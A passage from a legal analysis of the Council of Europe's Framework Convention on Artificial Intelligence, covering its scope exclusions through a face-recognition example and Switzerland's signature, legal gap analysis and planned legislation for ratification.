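The final clause does not solve this problem, because it refers only to "applicable" international law, which for each state means the obligations it already has. The United States, Canada and Japan are parties to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, but no court comparable to the one in Strasbourg enforces it. Mexico and several other Latin American states are also subject to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but the United States and Canada are not, because neither has ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The explanatory report has a similar limitation. It requires security measures that interfere with rights to have a basis in law, but to be necessary and proportionate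 only "as applicable" under a state's existing obligations.

### Face recognition at a railway station

Schneider's 2022 draft would have banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify people, and its only exclusion was for defence. Read literally, the draft would have stopped both the police and the intelligence service from using cameras at a railway station to compare passengers' faces with a watch list. Microsoft, commenting on that draft, argued for strict legal safeguards on police use of face recognition, including tests for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The January 2023 draft omitted the list of banned practices, and the adopted treaty does not ban face recognition.

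If a police force uses the cameras to find people wanted for robbery, the treaty applies. The state must assess the risks, including the risk that the program misidentifies members of some ethnic groups more often than others. It must also offer the treaty's remedies to a passenger detained because of a false match.

It is harder to tell whether the treaty applies if the police add suspected terrorists to the list. Preventing crime and protecting public security are ordinary police tasks, but the government could argue that searching for these suspects also concerns national security. The treaty might then cover the use of the same cameras to find some people on the list but not others.

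If an intelligence service uses the cameras to look for foreign spies, the state does not have to apply the treaty. A passenger whom the program wrongly flags would have to rely on other law. In Switzerland that includes the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court, while in the United States it would be mainly domestic law.

The treaty does not cover an army's use of the program to identify enemy fighters, although the laws of war still apply. If soldiers operate the station cameras to help the police catch robbers, the treaty probably applies, because Article 3(4) excludes only defence matters, not everything armed forces do.

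The developer's own tests may be covered as well. The research exclusion would normally apply to testing an unreleased program on volunteers in a laboratory, but it would not apply to testing the program on passengers without their knowledge, since that could violate their privacy.

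## Switzerland's signature and the law needed to ratify

The treaty does not yet bind Switzerland. The government has signed it but wants to change Swiss law before ratifying, and has not yet put a draft of those changes out for consultation.

### From an open review to a signature

In 2019 a federal working group concluded that existing Swiss law could broadly cope with AI. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, reopened the question on 22 November 2023, while the treaty talks were still going on. It asked OFCOM and the foreign ministry to report by the end of 2024 on ways of regulating AI that would be compatible with both the treaty and the EU's AI Act. The order left the outcome open. The resulting report, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) (BAKOM is OFCOM's German acronym), set out three approaches:

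- Switzerland could go on changing its laws sector by sector, without joining the treaty.
- It could ratify the treaty, either with heavier duties for the state than for companies or with similar duties for both.
- It could ratify and also follow the AI Act. This might make it easier to sell Swiss products in the EU, but would mean dense regulation at home.

The Federal Council chose the second approach on 12 February 2025. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department includes OFCOM, signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March. According to the Council of Europe (2025), this brought the number of signatories to 15.

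By then the treaty had been open for signature for more than six months, a long wait for the country whose official had chaired the talks. The government does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. The most likely reason is its review of AI regulation, since one of the three approaches it considered did not include the treaty. On 11 September 2024, six days after the first states signed in Vilnius, Rösti was still asking experts from business, academia and civil society how Switzerland should regulate AI. Signing in Vilnius would not have bound Switzerland, but it would have made the review look less open.

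### General rules, sector rules and voluntary codes

According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Federal Council chose to limit general rules to key areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Other legal changes will be as sector-specific as possible, and industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement the law.

The government plans further work in sectors including healthcare and transport. In transport, the rules on automated driving set duties of care for manufacturers, dealers, vehicle owners and users. Government lawyers expected these duties to also help implement the treaty's principles of transparency and accountability.

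The government aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. It counts economic freedom among those rights, as is standard in Swiss law. A company can therefore invoke a fundamental right to oppose a new AI rule, and a person harmed by the company's program can invoke one to support it.

### Where Swiss law falls short

The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) did most of the legal groundwork. Its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024) compares Swiss federal law with the treaty article by article. The office concluded that the treaty is generally not directly applicable, because its provisions set goals for states and leave the means to them. Someone in Switzerland could therefore seldom rely on the treaty alone in court. The constitution also requires Parliament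 to put important rules, including those on people's rights and duties, into a federal act, so the government cannot implement the treaty by ordinance alone.

The table combines the office's findings with examples of what is missing. Most of the examples come from *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

| Subject of the treaty article | Swiss law in 2024 | What the treaty calls for |
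|---|---|---|
| Democratic processes (Article 5) and public consultation (Article 19) | Sufficient | No new law for now |
| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Does not go far enough | Ways to identify AI-generated content, for example |
| Safe innovation (Article 13) | Does not go far enough | Supervised environments for testing AI systems |
| Remedies (Article 14) and procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Do not go far enough | Accessible remedies, and notice that one is dealing with a machine |
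| Risk and impact management (Article 16) | Isolated rules only | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights |
| Supervision (Article 26) | No authority covers the whole treaty | One or more independent bodies with enough powers and expertise |

Risk management and supervision will need the most new law. Swiss law does not define an AI system, and the office thought a definition was desirable because the duty to manage risks applies specifically to these systems. Switzerland already has independent supervisors, such as the data protection commissioner, but Parliament would have to extend their powers or create a new authority. If it divided the work among several supervisors, it would also have to regulate how they cooperate.

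Non-discrimination is less clear-cut. The office did not list it among the main shortcomings, but expected better transparency to make the existing equality rules more effective. This is plausible, since rejected job applicants can hardly prove discrimination if they don't know that a program ranked the applications. The government nevertheless plans to include rules on non-discrimination in its draft act.

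The office called its findings provisional. It had not examined all federal law, and it left out cantonal law. The cantons would have to implement the treaty in their own areas of responsibility, which include most of education and the handling of personal data by cantonal and local authorities. If the public office in the earlier hiring example belonged to a canton, its applicants would depend partly on cantonal law for protection.

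### Swiss companies and the intelligence service

Switzerland had made no Article 3 declaration on private companies by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The Federal Office of Justice doubted that Switzerland could rely on administrative or voluntary measures alone. Duties that restrict companies' economic freedom generally need a basis in a federal act, and the office thought self-regulation was unlikely to achieve the treaty's aims without some state action. It therefore assumed that Parliament would apply the treaty's provisions to companies. This would resemble Norway's choice, although the Swiss delegation had reportedly favoured the opt-in during the talks.

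But the office read those provisions narrowly. Fundamental rights in Switzerland mainly protect people from the state, although the constitution also requires authorities to give them effect between private parties where suitable. According to the office, the treaty would apply between private parties only where a fundamental right already does, or where courts recognise in future that one does. A customer whose robot mower cuts only half the lawn would normally have a warranty claim but no claim under the treaty.

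The private bank with the hiring program is a harder case. The Gender Equality Act already binds private employers, so the treaty would probably matter if the program ranked women lower because of their sex. If it rejected good candidates at random, the link to a fundamental right would be much weaker.

CMS expects ratification to have little direct effect on Swiss companies, and reads the February 2025 decision as applying mainly to public bodies. A Swiss declaration worded like Norway's could therefore sound more demanding than it would be in practice. Companies may still be affected indirectly, because CMS expects public bodies to write the treaty's requirements into their contracts with AI suppliers. The AI Act also applies to Swiss companies that supply AI systems for use in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, so many exporters will face stricter rules than the treaty's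 anyway.

The Swiss delegation wanted the treaty to cover national security in full, according to the office's analysis, which fills a gap in the delegation's published comments of September 2022. Hoxtell's interviewees attributed the same position to the United States. The office saw no reason to depart from the delegation's position and assumed that the treaty would apply to the Federal Intelligence Service, within the usual limits that Swiss law allows on fundamental rights. If Parliament agreed, a railway passenger whom the service's cameras wrongly flagged as a spy could have the treaty's protections in Switzerland, although the treaty does not require this.

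### A later consultation and the steps after it

The government originally wanted to have a bill for public consultation and a plan for non-legislative measures ready by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* assigns the bill to the Federal Office of Justice and the plan to OFCOM, while the foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law helps to coordinate. All three had sent members to the Swiss delegation in Strasbourg, so the offices now writing the law know the compromises behind the treaty.

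The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) involved outsiders before drafting was complete. It prepared a working conference for 27 October 2025, with sessions by topic, and circulated its *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) in advance. In February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting at which the media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports broad support for combining law with voluntary measures, partly because legislation usually takes several years.

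On 28 October 2026 OFCOM gave spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. The draft act will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Chancellery's earlier description did not mention risk assessment, on which Swiss law has little.

OFCOM published two documents on the same day:

- The report on sectoral measures draws on a survey of all federal agencies. It gives an overview of current and planned measures on AI in areas such as transport, energy, health and the media.
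- The guide to an AI code of conduct helps associations and companies to write voluntary rules. It offers sample text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a code.

Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) fairly describes the documents as an interim report. Neither changes the law, and OFCOM still says it aims to produce the implementation plan. The guide could help a company that wants to act early. But if the Federal Office of Justice is right about voluntary measures, the guide alone cannot meet Switzerland's duty to address the risks from private AI.

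The remaining steps follow the usual Swiss procedure for a treaty that requires new federal law:

1. The Federal Council opens the consultation, in which cantons, parties, associations and anyone else can comment, normally for at least three months.
2. It revises the draft and sends it to Parliament together with the treaty.
3. Both chambers approve the treaty and adopt the legal changes.
4. Opponents have 100 days to demand a popular vote, for which they need 50,000 signatures or the support of eight cantons.
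5. If nobody demands a vote, or if voters accept the proposal, the Federal Council can ratify the treaty and make its Article 3 declaration.

With a consultation in spring 2027, even a smooth passage could easily last until 2029.

### Four ratifications short

Swiss ratification would not necessarily bring the treaty into force. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU counts towards the five but is not a Council of Europe member, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

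Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the 21 are Council of Europe members, and none of those had ratified. No EU state has signed individually, so for now the three ratifications by members that the treaty needs to enter into force must come from countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Switzerland. Switzerland could still be among the states that bring the treaty into force, but only because the others have also been slow to ratify.

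### Lean rules or a stronger treaty

Swiss business supports the government's restraint. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), the business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision, on the understanding that Switzerland would keep its existing legal framework and adapt it only where needed. A year later, in *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), it rejected AI-specific legislation, especially on the EU model, and warned that premature rules could stifle the technology. Opposing a copy of the AI Act fits the government's approach. Rejecting all AI-specific law is harder to reconcile with ratification, because the treaty requires rules on assessing the risks of AI systems, and Switzerland has no such rules. They would be specific to AI even if Parliament put them into existing acts.

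Rösti also called for international AI regulation within as lean a framework as possible, in Geneva on 8 July 2026, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). He had told the February advisory meeting that businesses needed room to innovate, but that the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer.

Others want Switzerland to seek stronger rules as host of an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. In October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks.

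In the autumn session, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that went further. It would instruct the government to use the summit to start a process towards a binding international agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposed the motion but shared some of the signatories' concerns.

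The Framework Convention has no duties specific to the most capable models, so ratifying it would not give the motion's supporters what they want. But the convention also gives Rösti a reasonable argument for keeping any new agreement lean. Even though it is a treaty of general principles, it took two years to negotiate and has only one party more than two years after it opened for signature. The government opposes the motion but would have to act on it if both chambers adopted it.
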